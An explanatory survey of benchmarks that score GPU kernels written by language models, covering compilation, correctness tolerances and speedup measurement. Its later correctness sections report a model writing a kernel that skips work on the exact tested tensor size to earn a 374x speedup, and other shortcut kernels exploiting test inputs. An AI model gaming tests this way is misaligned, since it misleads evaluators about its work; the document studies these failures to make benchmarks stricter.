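# Measuring GPU code written by language models: compilation, correctness and speed

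## How GPU kernels work and how benchmarks score them

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) across many threads at once, each handling a small piece of the data. Kernels do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning and in much scientific software. Fast kernels are hard to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. After NVIDIA released its Hopper generation of GPUs, engineers needed two more years to adapt FlashAttention to it.

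Language models now write kernels too, and researchers grade these kernels with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and the software that runs the answers. A benchmark may record whether a kernel compiles, whether its output matches that of a trusted program, and how fast it runs. A kernel that does well on one of these measures often does poorly on another, mostly because of the hardware.

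### Threads, blocks and memory

A program that uses a GPU starts on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, which launches kernels on the GPU. One launch often starts millions of threads, all running the same code. Adding two lists of numbers, A and B, is the usual first example. Each thread does this:

```
i = (block number × threads per block) + thread number within the block
if i < length of the lists:
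    C[i] = A[i] + B[i]
```

Each thread has a different combination of block and thread numbers, so each adds a different pair. The check on the second line matters because the number of threads rarely equals the length of the list. Without it, the kernel would still compile, but some threads would reach past the end of the data.

Threads form blocks, and the blocks of one launch form a grid. As NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains, the GPU places each block on a single streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of its computing units. Threads within a block can therefore exchange data and wait for one another, but threads in different blocks generally cannot, since the GPU may run the blocks in any order. The hardware runs a block's threads in groups of 32, called warps. When an "if" statement sends half of a warp down each of two paths, each half idles while the other works.

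A GPU has several layers of memory. Each thread keeps its working values in registers, and the threads of a block share a memory, called shared memory, that the programmer manages by hand. Both are on the SM and are very fast. The L1 cache uses the same physical storage as shared memory, but the hardware fills it automatically. All the SMs share a larger L2 cache. The next layer is main GPU memory, which holds the inputs and outputs of every kernel. *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization* (Elafrou and Collignon, 2024) lists the sizes for NVIDIA's H200, which has 132 SMs, each with about 65,000 registers and 256 KiB of combined L1 cache and shared memory. The chip also has 50 MB of L2 cache and 141 GB of main memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The L1 cache and shared memory of all the SMs total roughly 35 MB, about a four-thousandth of main memory.

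The pattern in which threads read main memory matters as much as the number of reads. The hardware fetches data in pieces of 32 bytes. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* describes the two extremes for a warp whose threads each need one 4-byte number. If the numbers are side by side in memory, four fetches bring in exactly the 128 bytes the warp needs. If they are 32 bytes or more apart, the warp needs 32 fetches and moves 1,024 bytes to use the same 128. Two kernels can therefore return identical answers even though one moves eight times as much data as the other.

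Each SM also contains two kinds of arithmetic unit: ordinary CUDA cores, which work on one element at a time, and Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix and add up the results in a single step. Tensor Cores are much faster at matrix multiplication. NVIDIA rates its A100 GPU at 19.5 trillion operations a second on standard 32-bit numbers without Tensor Cores. With them, the rate is 156 trillion in TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits of each number, and 312 trillion in 16-bit format. Some of the extra speed comes from lower precision, so a benchmark's designers have to decide how much loss of precision to accept.

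### Memory-bound, compute-bound and fusion

A kernel reads data, does arithmetic on it and writes the result. When enough threads are active at once, moving data and doing arithmetic overlap, so the running time is roughly the time taken by the slower one. A kernel is memory-bound if moving the data takes longer and compute-bound if the arithmetic does.

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* shows how to calculate whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a task's speed. A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs divided by the number of bytes it moves. The task is compute-bound if its intensity is higher than the GPU's peak arithmetic rate divided by the GPU's memory bandwidth, and memory-bound if it is lower. For the older V100, that threshold is about 139 operations per byte (125 trillion operations a second divided by 900 gigabytes a second).

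ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, does one operation for every two bytes it reads and two bytes it writes. Its intensity is 0.25, so it is heavily memory-bound. A linear layer (in essence a matrix multiplication) with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has an intensity of 315 when it processes 512 examples together, so it is compute-bound. With a single example, the same layer's intensity drops to 1 and it becomes memory-bound. The size of the input can therefore change what limits a kernel.

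This scheme doesn't cover very small tasks. In *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, Horace He (2022) groups the remaining time under "overhead", which is the time that Python, the surrounding software and the kernel launch take before the GPU does anything useful. On a tiny input, overhead can be nearly all of the running time.

Fusion is the main way to speed up memory-bound work. It combines several operations in one kernel, so that intermediate results never go through main memory. Horace He's example takes the cosine of every number in a list and then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels read the list, write the intermediate values, read them back and write the answer, which makes four passes through main memory. A fused kernel needs two passes and takes about half the time. This is hardly longer than a single cosine takes, because most of the time is spent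 moving data. Fusion helps much less with a large matrix multiplication, whose speed is limited by arithmetic.

### CUDA, Triton and PyTorch

CUDA is NVIDIA's C++-based language for writing kernels. In its traditional form, the programmer writes code for a single thread, as in the addition example, and controls the blocks and shared memory directly. Triton is a Python-based language in which the programmer describes what a whole block does, and the compiler divides the work among threads. *TRITONBENCH* (Li, Li et al., 2025) reports that Triton automatically groups memory reads and uses Tensor Cores, but that programmers must still work out memory addresses and access patterns and spend much effort on tuning.

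Most people who build neural networks use PyTorch, a Python library with ready-made kernels, instead of writing their own. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, with separate kernels for each. This mode, called eager PyTorch, cannot fuse operations into one kernel because each operation runs before the program reaches the next. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, examines a stretch of the program before running it and can fuse operations into fewer kernels.

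Eager mode is still hard to beat on some operations. It runs matrix products and convolutions (the sliding-filter operation common in image models) through cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's highly tuned libraries. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) reports that the small code model it tests cannot match this baseline on compute-bound work. A generated kernel has its best chance of beating eager PyTorch on a chain of small memory-bound steps, but much of that advantage may disappear against torch.compile.

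### The stages of scoring

A harness is the software that compiles, tests and times generated code. Most harnesses that measure speed run the same stages in the same order.

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The language model receives a task and writes code, once or several times | What does the model produce with this prompt and this many attempts? |
| Compile | A compiler builds the code | Is the code valid in its language? |
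| Run | The harness calls the kernel on test inputs | Does it finish without crashing? |
| Compare with a reference | The harness checks the outputs against those of a trusted program, within a tolerance | Are the answers right on these inputs? |
| Time | The harness runs the kernel repeatedly and measures how long it takes | How fast is it on this GPU? |
| Compare with a baseline | The harness divides the baseline's running time by the kernel's | Is it faster than the existing alternative? |
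| Aggregate | The harness combines the results of all tasks | How well does the model do across the whole set? |

The tolerance allows for small differences between the outputs of correct programs. Computers round intermediate results, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order may produce different last digits.

Kernels that fail one stage do not go on to the next, so an average speedup usually covers only the kernels that passed the correctness test. Two models' averages may therefore cover different sets of tasks. A model that solves only the tasks that are easy to speed up can have a higher average than one that solves every task.

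### KernelBench

Most later work builds on KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford and Princeton released in February 2025. It has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a convolution followed by adding a constant and applying a ReLU, where fusion should improve speed. Level 3 has 50 complete neural network architectures, including AlexNet, an image classifier, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

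Every task is a short PyTorch program. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, an introduction by the Stanford group behind the benchmark, uses the addition of two lists as its illustration. In outline:

```
Given:     class Model       forward(a, b) returns a + b
           get_inputs()      makes two random lists of 128 numbers
Required:  class ModelNew    same inputs and outputs, own GPU code inside
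```

The language model has to write ModelNew, choosing which of the original operations to replace and whether to use CUDA, Triton or another kernel language. The published solution, which was also written by a language model, follows the addition kernel shown earlier and uses blocks of 256 threads. For 128 numbers, it needs only one block, which runs on one SM. Half of the block's threads do nothing, and the rest of the GPU is idle. The solution is correct, but a task this small is almost useless for measuring speed, because the overhead takes much longer than the arithmetic.

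To grade an answer, the harness generates five sets of random inputs of the prescribed size and runs both the answer and the original PyTorch code on them. Their outputs must agree on all five sets within an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.01. Scaling Intelligence Lab calls this tolerance generous and chose it to allow for lower precision and different algorithms. The harness then times both programs over repeated trials. The headline score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and runs more than p times as fast as the PyTorch code. Later work found gaps in these tests, and Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* changed the problem sizes and added more varied random inputs.

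Two of the early successes show where speedups come from. One Level 2 task multiplies two matrices, halves the result, sums it along one dimension and scales the sums. A language model fused all four steps into one kernel, which ran 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch. One Level 1 task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The PyTorch program builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and then multiplies the two matrices in the ordinary way. Several models wrote kernels that scale each row instead, which gives the same answer, and Ouyang and colleagues measured a speedup of 13 times. This speedup came more from simple algebra and an inefficient baseline than from skill in GPU programming.

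At the time, the best models beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks when given one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. DeepSeek R1 beat it on 49 of 250 tasks (12% of Level 1, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3). OpenAI's o1 beat it on 40 tasks, and GPT-4o on far fewer.

Those figures are now out of date. In March 2026, *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported kernels faster than eager PyTorch on 90.4% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, and on 98.4% for its own system, which was trained to write CUDA. But the size of the advance depends a good deal on how the kernels are tested and timed. In May 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with stricter correctness tests and let the PyTorch baseline use Tensor Cores in TF32. The best of the seven, GPT-5.5, produced correct kernels that ran on average at 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch.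 Under the standard procedure, its average speedup was 1.43.

### ComputeEval and pass@k

NVIDIA's benchmark, ComputeEval, leaves speed out of its main score. Its tasks are described in plain English, with supporting files, and cover CUDA programming broadly, including launching kernels, managing memory and coordinating threads. Inspect Evals' *ComputeEval*, a version in the UK government's collection of evaluations, counts a solution as correct if it compiles and passes tests hidden from the model. For some problems the code must also contain particular functions, so a program that gets the right answer without them fails. The harness can time passing solutions but does not by default, and a kernel a hundred times slower than it should be normally gets full marks if it finishes within the time limit.

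ComputeEval has also grown harder, which complicates comparisons across releases. It began in 2025 with 128 problems. When NVIDIA expanded it to 232, Claude Sonnet 4.0's score fell from 64% to 55%, and NVIDIA's *Benchmarking LLMs on AI-Generated CUDA Code with ComputeEval 2025.2* attributes the general decline in scores to harder problems. On the third release, with 406 problems, Inspect Evals recorded 60.3% for GPT-5.2. These scores aren't comparable to KernelBench scores that require a speedup, because a correct but slow program passes ComputeEval but fails KernelBench's speed requirement.

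NVIDIA reports its results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated attempts passes. The measure comes from HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of Python problems. An evaluator could simply draw k attempts per problem and look for a success, but the outcome would depend heavily on luck. The usual method generates a larger number of attempts, n, counts the c correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

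The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three are correct. For k = 1, the result is 0.3. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71.

The rise from pass@1 to pass@3 also gives a hint of how a model fails. In NVIDIA's *Announcing ComputeEval, an Open Source Framework for Evaluating LLMs on CUDA*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.61 on pass@1 and 0.74 on pass@3. If it had a 61% chance of solving every problem on each independent attempt, its pass@3 would have been about 0.94. The smaller gain suggests that its failures were concentrated on particular problems, which it got wrong almost every time.

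## What a compile rate shows

A compile rate is the share of generated programs that build without error. It is easy to measure because it requires no test inputs or reference program. The correctness rate can't exceed it, because a program that doesn't build can't return the right answer. The gap between the two rates ranges from a few percentage points to more than fifty.

### What a compiler checks

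A compiler translates source code into instructions for the hardware. It stops with an error if the code breaks the language's grammar, uses a name that doesn't exist or gives a function the wrong type of data. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such errors from 2025 models. One program called a number-conversion function that CUDA does not have. Another passed a decimal number to a CUDA function that adds up values across a warp and accepts only integers. In Triton kernels, models sometimes used Python's logarithm function instead of Triton's.

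The compiler has no description of the task, so it cannot check the mathematics. If a formula needs a factor of one half and the model leaves it out, the program still compiles. An ordinary compiler also does not work out what will happen when thousands of threads run together. For example, the addition kernel described earlier compiles even without its bounds check. A kernel also compiles if one thread reads a value from shared memory before another thread has written it.

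Programmers find such errors with separate tools that monitor the program while it runs. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* describes four, none of which would detect the missing one half. Memcheck reports reads and writes outside the permitted memory, and racecheck reports threads that conflict over shared memory. Initcheck checks for reads of memory that the program never filled, and synccheck checks for invalid use of the instructions that make threads wait for one another.

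Triton normally compiles a kernel when the program first calls it, so a harness has to run the program to find out whether the kernel compiles. Some benchmarks therefore report a "compile rate" that counts only kernels whose call also succeeds.

### CUDABench: almost everything compiles

*CUDABench* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 CUDA tasks in linear algebra, deep learning, image processing, data analytics, signal processing, and scientific simulation and finance. Each kernel appears at five input sizes, and inputs across the benchmark range from a few kilobytes to over a gigabyte.

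Every task has three prompts. Level 1 describes the algorithm and explains how to implement it in CUDA, including how to divide the work among threads. Level 2 describes only the algorithm. Level 3 gives little more than the task's name and the format of its inputs and outputs. One task is the Haar wavelet transform, which repeatedly splits a signal into scaled sums and differences of neighbouring values. Its Level 1 prompt gives the formulas, the places to store the results, and the number of blocks and threads. Its Level 3 prompt is a one-sentence request for the transform of a signal with 8,192 elements.

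The harness builds each program with NVIDIA's standard CUDA compiler and tests it on random inputs. These are the results with one attempt per prompt:

| Model | Compiled, Level 1 | Correct, Level 1 | Compiled, Level 3 | Correct, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 85.8% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 83.0% | 96.8% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 49.8% |
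| Qwen3 Max | 93.8% | 76.8% | 92.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.4% | 79.8% | 92.4% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 87.0% | 55.2% | 86.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6% | 69.8% | 76.4% | 49.0% |

For most models, removing the explanations from the prompt barely changes the compile rate but lowers correctness by 13 to 26 percentage points. Between Level 1 and Level 3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's compile rate drops by less than one point, while its correctness drops by more than 22. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs compile slightly more often at Level 3, where about 47% compile but fail the correctness test and 3.6% fail to compile.

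The compile rate is also a poor guide to which model is better. Kimi K2 Thinking has the lowest compile rate at Level 1, yet it solves more tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 because roughly 85% of its compiled programs are correct, compared with 68% of DeepSeek's.

Zhu and colleagues think the models write CUDA's syntax well but mishandle thread synchronisation and the edges of the data. They attribute the fall at Level 3 to missing knowledge of the algorithms. This is plausible, particularly since Claude fails 85% of the Level 3 tasks in simulation and finance. But some of the fall may come from the prompts. The one-sentence Haar prompt gives neither the number of blocks nor the order in which to store the results. Unless the format description specifies both, a model's code could compute a valid transform and still fail because it arranges the results differently.

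### KernelBenchX: from compiled to correct in Triton

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap in Triton. It compared five ways of generating kernels on 176 tasks in 15 categories, such as activation functions, matrix multiplication and fusion.

The first stage, called compiling, is a broader test than CUDABench's compile test. The program must contain a valid kernel, and the harness must be able to import, compile and call the program without a crash. The second stage compares the program's outputs with a reference, using both ordinary random inputs and random inputs with a few values multiplied by 50. The multiplied values can expose a kernel that works only on typical numbers.

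| Method | How it generates kernels | Compiled and ran | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAK | An agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 that revises its kernels over three rounds | 68.8% | 30.7% |
| KernelAgent | Three parallel workers, also using DeepSeek-V3.2, with up to five rounds of revision each | 64.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude | A general model, one attempt | 45.5% | 22.7% |
| AutoTriton | A model trained to write Triton, one attempt | 36.4% | 17.0% |
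| KernelLLM (DeepSeek-Coder in the paper's text) | A code model, one attempt | 1.7% | 0.0% |

KernelAgent's compile rate is almost 19 percentage points higher than Claude's, but Claude solves twice as many tasks. Of the 19 tasks KernelAgent solves, 16 are Math tasks, which mostly apply an explicit formula.

KernelAgent's exact compile rate is uncertain. The paper gives 64.2% in its main results, but its breakdown by category adds up to 77 compiled tasks out of 176, or 44%. Most of the compiled kernels are incorrect at either rate, with a sixth correct at the higher rate and a quarter at the lower.

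The type of task matters more for correctness than for compiling. Wang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results of the four methods that solved at least one task. Method and task category each explained about 5% of the variation in whether a kernel compiled. For correctness, category explained 9.4% and method 3.3%. Most of the variation has other causes, but the results for individual categories fit this pattern. More than half of the compiled Math kernels were correct, compared with a quarter of the compiled Fusion kernels.

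Quantization was the extreme case. It means storing numbers in fewer bits, here 8 or 4, along with a scale factor for recovering their approximate values. A kernel has to set the scale, convert the numbers, do the calculation and convert the result back. Averaged over the same four methods, 41.7% of the quantization kernels compiled and none were correct. There were only six quantization tasks, so 41.7% is 10 kernels out of 24. All 10 contained the required conversion steps, which the first stage checked for, but their results were wrong even though the tests allowed for some lost precision. The tests accepted a relative error of up to 5% or 10%, depending on the task, and also set limits on two other measures of error.

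### A kernel that averages the padding

One KernelBenchX task asks for a single kernel that takes the exponential of every number in a list and then averages the results. GEAK wrote a kernel that compiled and ran but returned the wrong average. In simplified form, each block does this:

```
x = load this block's numbers, with 0 in any place past the end of the list
e = exp(x)
s = sum of all values in e
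if this is block 0: output = 0
output = output + s
```

Triton blocks have a fixed size, so the last block usually extends past the end of the list. The kernel fills the extra places with zeros, which would add nothing to an ordinary sum. But this kernel takes the exponential before it sums, and exp(0) = 1, so each padded place adds 1 to the total.

For a list of 1,000 zeros, every exponential is 1, so the correct average is 1. With a block size of 1,024, the kernel also includes 24 padded places, so it adds up 1,024 ones and divides by 1,000, which gives 1.024. A list of 1,024 numbers would need no padding, and the answer would be right. The error shrinks as the list grows, because the number of padded places stays below the block size.

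The kernel needs only a small fix, either padding with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, or setting the surplus places to zero after taking the exponential. Each line of the faulty version is valid Triton and would be correct in some other kernel, so the compiler reports no error. The same mistake can occur in softmax, a common operation that takes exponentials and divides each by their sum. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) plants documented errors in kernels to test a checking tool, and zero padding in softmax is one of them.

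The listing has another flaw when a list is long enough to need several blocks. Block 0 sets the output to zero, and every block then adds its own sum. This works only if block 0 clears the output before any other block adds to it, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that order. If block 1 adds its sum first, block 0 erases it. The kernel may therefore give different answers on different runs.

### When compiling is the main obstacle

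In some experiments, most failures occur during compilation. Xing and colleagues tested GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on kernels used to run language models. The models wrote CUDA and Triton for NVIDIA's B200 GPU, and an agent returned the benchmark results to them so they could revise their code. Of the 32 correctness errors analyzed, 30 were compilation errors and two were runtime or numerical errors.

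Many of these compilation errors involved details of the language. For example, models tried to index a Triton constant that can't be indexed, or combined data of incompatible shapes. Models often corrected invented function names after several rounds of feedback. Xing and colleagues attribute the Triton mistakes to the scarcity of Triton code in training data, but the models still wrote correct code more often in Triton than in CUDA.

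*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 56 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks in both CUDA and Triton. Only the language changed, while the hardware, prompts and tests stayed the same. On its first attempt, the model solved none of the tasks in CUDA and six (10.7%) in Triton.

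The cause lay mostly outside the kernels. A CUDA answer to a KernelBench task also needs C++ code that runs on the CPU, launches the kernel and connects it to Python. Compilation errors in this setup code caused 80% of the CUDA failures. The errors typically involved C++ templates, build settings and the names that link C++ functions to Python. Triton code is already Python and needs much less setup code. The score of zero is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model can write the part that runs on the GPU, because the harness rarely got to test that part. The Triton score is better evidence, and it is still low. Most of the remaining failures came from the kernel itself, where the model computed the wrong memory positions or masked the wrong elements.

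Newer models also often write code that fails to compile when the language and hardware are less familiar. *EdgeKernelBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 650 tasks for a phone processor and two small computer boards. The models wrote in the internal language of TVM, an open-source compiler that translates one program for many kinds of hardware. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, compiled 73.5% of the tasks and solved 64.5% in one attempt, so about three quarters of its failures were compile errors.

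But TVM is also stricter than an ordinary CUDA compiler. It rejects some programs that place data in the wrong kind of memory or synchronise threads incorrectly. In CUDA, comparable mistakes can compile and then produce wrong answers. Because the two compilers catch different errors, comparing the 73.5% with GPT-5.2's 93.4% on CUDABench doesn't show which model writes more valid code.

Limits or bugs in the compiler can also cause failures. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gave models the same 110 Triton tasks on six hardware platforms, including several Chinese accelerators. On chips from Moore Threads, the software repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On chips from Iluvatar CoreX, unsupported functions, language features or data types affected at least 10 of the 110 tasks, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. These failures lower a model's score even if the same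 Triton code would work on an NVIDIA GPU.

Better tools can remove much of the difficulty. In *AscendCraft* (2026), the model writes kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips in a simpler intermediate language, and further steps translate them into Ascend's own. Of 52 kernels, 98.1% compiled and 90.4% were correct. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Ascend code directly, only 13.0% of its kernels were correct on the same benchmark.

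### When a compile rate separates models

For strong models writing CUDA or Triton, the compile rate is close to 100%. On CUDABench's hardest prompts, six of the seven models reach at least 99% when only one of three attempts has to compile, but their correctness rates range from 59.8% to 70.6%. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, every Triton kernel from GPT-5.6 compiled and 91.1% were correct, so the compile rate would not distinguish GPT-5.6 from a model that solved everything. It does show how far behind the weaker models are. For example, 68% of the kernels from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed to compile.

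A near-perfect compile rate on one benchmark doesn't imply one on another. GPT-5.6-sol's compile rate in *EdgeKernelBench* also varies with program size. On the board with an NVIDIA GPU, 81.6% of its programs for single operations compiled, but only 40.0% of its programs for the largest tasks did. Those tasks include complete small neural networks.

Compile rates again vary widely between models when the language is unfamiliar. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on tasks from Alibaba's production systems, using FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in training data. Compile rates ran from 60.9% for GLM-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5. Correctness ran from 46.2% to 92.0%, with the models in nearly the same order. Of the 683 failures, 365 happened at the compile stage, 232 of them from GLM-5.1. Among the stronger agents,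 the compile rate again gave little information. Another 257 kernels compiled and ran but returned wrong values.

A high compile rate doesn't prove that a model has learned a language, even a new one. The compile stage used by Yang and colleagues also accepts programs that pass the work to PyTorch or to a chip maker's ready-made kernels. Qwen3.7-Max had a compile rate of 97.1% and a correctness rate of 84.8%, but on average its programs spent only 43.8% of their GPU time in FlyDSL kernels.

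## What passing the correctness tests shows

The result of a correctness test depends on which inputs the benchmark's designers use and how much they let a kernel's output differ from the reference output. Lenient choices let wrong kernels pass, and strict ones can fail correct kernels.

### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and a kernel that splits a long sum among thousands of threads uses a different order from one that adds the numbers in sequence. The comparison therefore has to allow small differences. For example, the standard 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits, and the numbers it can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1.

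Most harnesses compare outputs with a PyTorch function called torch.allclose or a close variant of it. The function goes through the two outputs number by number and accepts them if every pair x and y satisfies

$$|x - y| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |y|$$

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows more for larger numbers. In KernelBench, x comes from the reference and y from the generated kernel. If both tolerances are 0.01 and the reference returns 100, the harness accepts anything from about 99 to 101. If the reference returns 0.001, it accepts anything from about −0.009 to 0.011, so a result with the wrong sign can pass.

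KernelBench now sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, but there is no common standard. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses whose tolerances for 32-bit outputs range from 0.00001 to 0.01, so the same kernel can pass in one harness and fail in another.

A designer can also derive the tolerance from rounding error. Rounding errors partly cancel, so the error in a sum of N terms grows roughly with √N. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) allow an error of about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where ε is the relative spacing of the number format (about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers). For a sum of 4,096 numbers of around 1, the tolerance is about 0.00003, which is about 300 times stricter than 0.01.

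### A tensor of zeros that passes

A fixed error tolerance is too loose when the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance. KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. Softmax turns each row into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times that, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. It also passes at the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, which is still about 40 times the average output.

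Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 tasks of KernelBench's Level 1 and found four that a tensor of zeros can pass at the 16-bit tolerance. Zeros can also pass two of these, softmax and a norm, at the 32-bit tolerance. Two of the team's own generated kernels had already passed because of this flaw. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and was credited with a 283x speedup. The team investigated only because softmax is memory-bound, and no kernel could move the required data that much faster than PyTorch.

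The other kernel had a more believable speedup of 1.74 and was the team's best result for two days. It cut each row into 384 pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece separately, so every row added up to 384 instead of 1. The harness also checked for cheating by searching for calls to ready-made libraries, but these kernels made none. Nobody had trained the model to raise its score on this test, so both kernels may simply be mistakes that the test missed.

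Smaller bugs also pass. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, got three other faulty softmax kernels through KernelBench's test. One lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for one another. Another skipped half the output positions, and the third stored every value one place too far to the right.

The problem grows with the size of the task. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest error in softmax that can go undetected at a tolerance of 0.01. It is 39% of the output with 64 columns and 2,500 times the output with 393,216 columns. The larger task sizes in KernelBench v0.1 improve the timing measurements, but for softmax the longer rows weaken the correctness test.

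A few tasks have a deeper flaw, because their correct output hardly depends on the input. METR, which evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks when it re-evaluated KernelBench in 2025. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR's reasons included outputs smaller than the tolerance and formulas that reduce to a constant. The lab repaired many tasks, but Zhang and colleagues still found three in Level 2 whose correct answer is always zero. One reduces each row to its maximum, then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. A kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything is correct here and can reach a speedup of 30 to 200 times. A correctness test can't prevent this, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the three tasks.

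### Inputs that hide mistakes

Many KernelBench tasks draw their random inputs from the range 0 to 1. ReLU only changes negative numbers, so it does nothing to these inputs, and a kernel that leaves it out still passes, however many inputs the test draws from that range.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, found that adding more random inputs exposed problems in few additional kernels. They tested 838 published CUDA kernels that language models had written for KernelBench tasks. Five random inputs per kernel exposed a problem in 177 of them, and 32 random inputs exposed one in 179. Using 32 inputs of eight different kinds exposed problems in 289 kernels. Extreme values, such as all zeros or very large numbers, exposed problems in 309.

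GPT-5.5 took advantage of the positive inputs in a kernel that Zhang and colleagues describe. In outline:

```
if x has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns: return x unchanged
otherwise: run a real ReLU kernel on x
```

The first line contains the tensor size that KernelBench tests. The kernel does no work on tensors of that size, and its recorded speedup was 374, the highest in the experiment. A test that only varied the shape would reach the second line, where the code is correct. Only a tensor of the original size that contains negative numbers exposes the shortcut.

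*KernelBench-Verified* therefore keeps the shapes fixed and changes the values. It runs each kernel on the original inputs and on three hidden variants, in which those inputs are multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel must pass all four. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models had written a kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on a variant. Twenty-six of these tasks were single operations. The negated inputs exposed the most failures.

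The other two variants mainly expose numerical mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalization kernel that calculates the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs only one pass over the data, but when those two values are nearly equal, rounding leaves few correct digits in their difference. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 on the inputs multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 on those multiplied by 0.01.

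Zhang and colleagues left the shapes unchanged because specialising a kernel for one size is a normal way to make it faster. The tests therefore miss errors at the edges of the data when the tested size doesn't trigger them. The hidden inputs also didn't remove every shortcut. Two language models acting as judges both flagged six of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual review confirmed that four used shortcuts. These shortcuts exploited the test inputs and sizes given in the prompt, and disappeared when Zhang and colleagues took those details out.

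### What planted faults reveal about the tests

Mutation analysis measures a test by planting small faults in correct programs and counting how many the test detects. Du and colleagues applied it to KernelBench, using fixed rules to produce 10,303 altered versions of correct CUDA kernels for 188 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. Some changes are harmless, so they counted only the 7,384 versions for which they had found a valid input that exposes a fault. KernelBench's standard test, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of these.

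| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus becomes a minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | The kernel swaps two axes | 14.4% |
| Semantic | A fused kernel applies its steps in the wrong order | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The bounds check is missing | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | A barrier is missing | 27.8% |
| Precision | The kernel adds up a total in 16-bit format | 78.6% |

Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because these faults change almost every output. Boundary faults often go undetected because the official input sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. A missing barrier causes errors only when one thread runs ahead of another, which may not happen during a short test.

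Most of the missed precision faults come from a single rule, which stores a result in 16-bit format. KernelBench set its original tolerance partly to allow lower precision, so storing a result this way is a fault only if the task forbids it. Without that rule, the test would miss about 15% of all faults instead of 16.9%.

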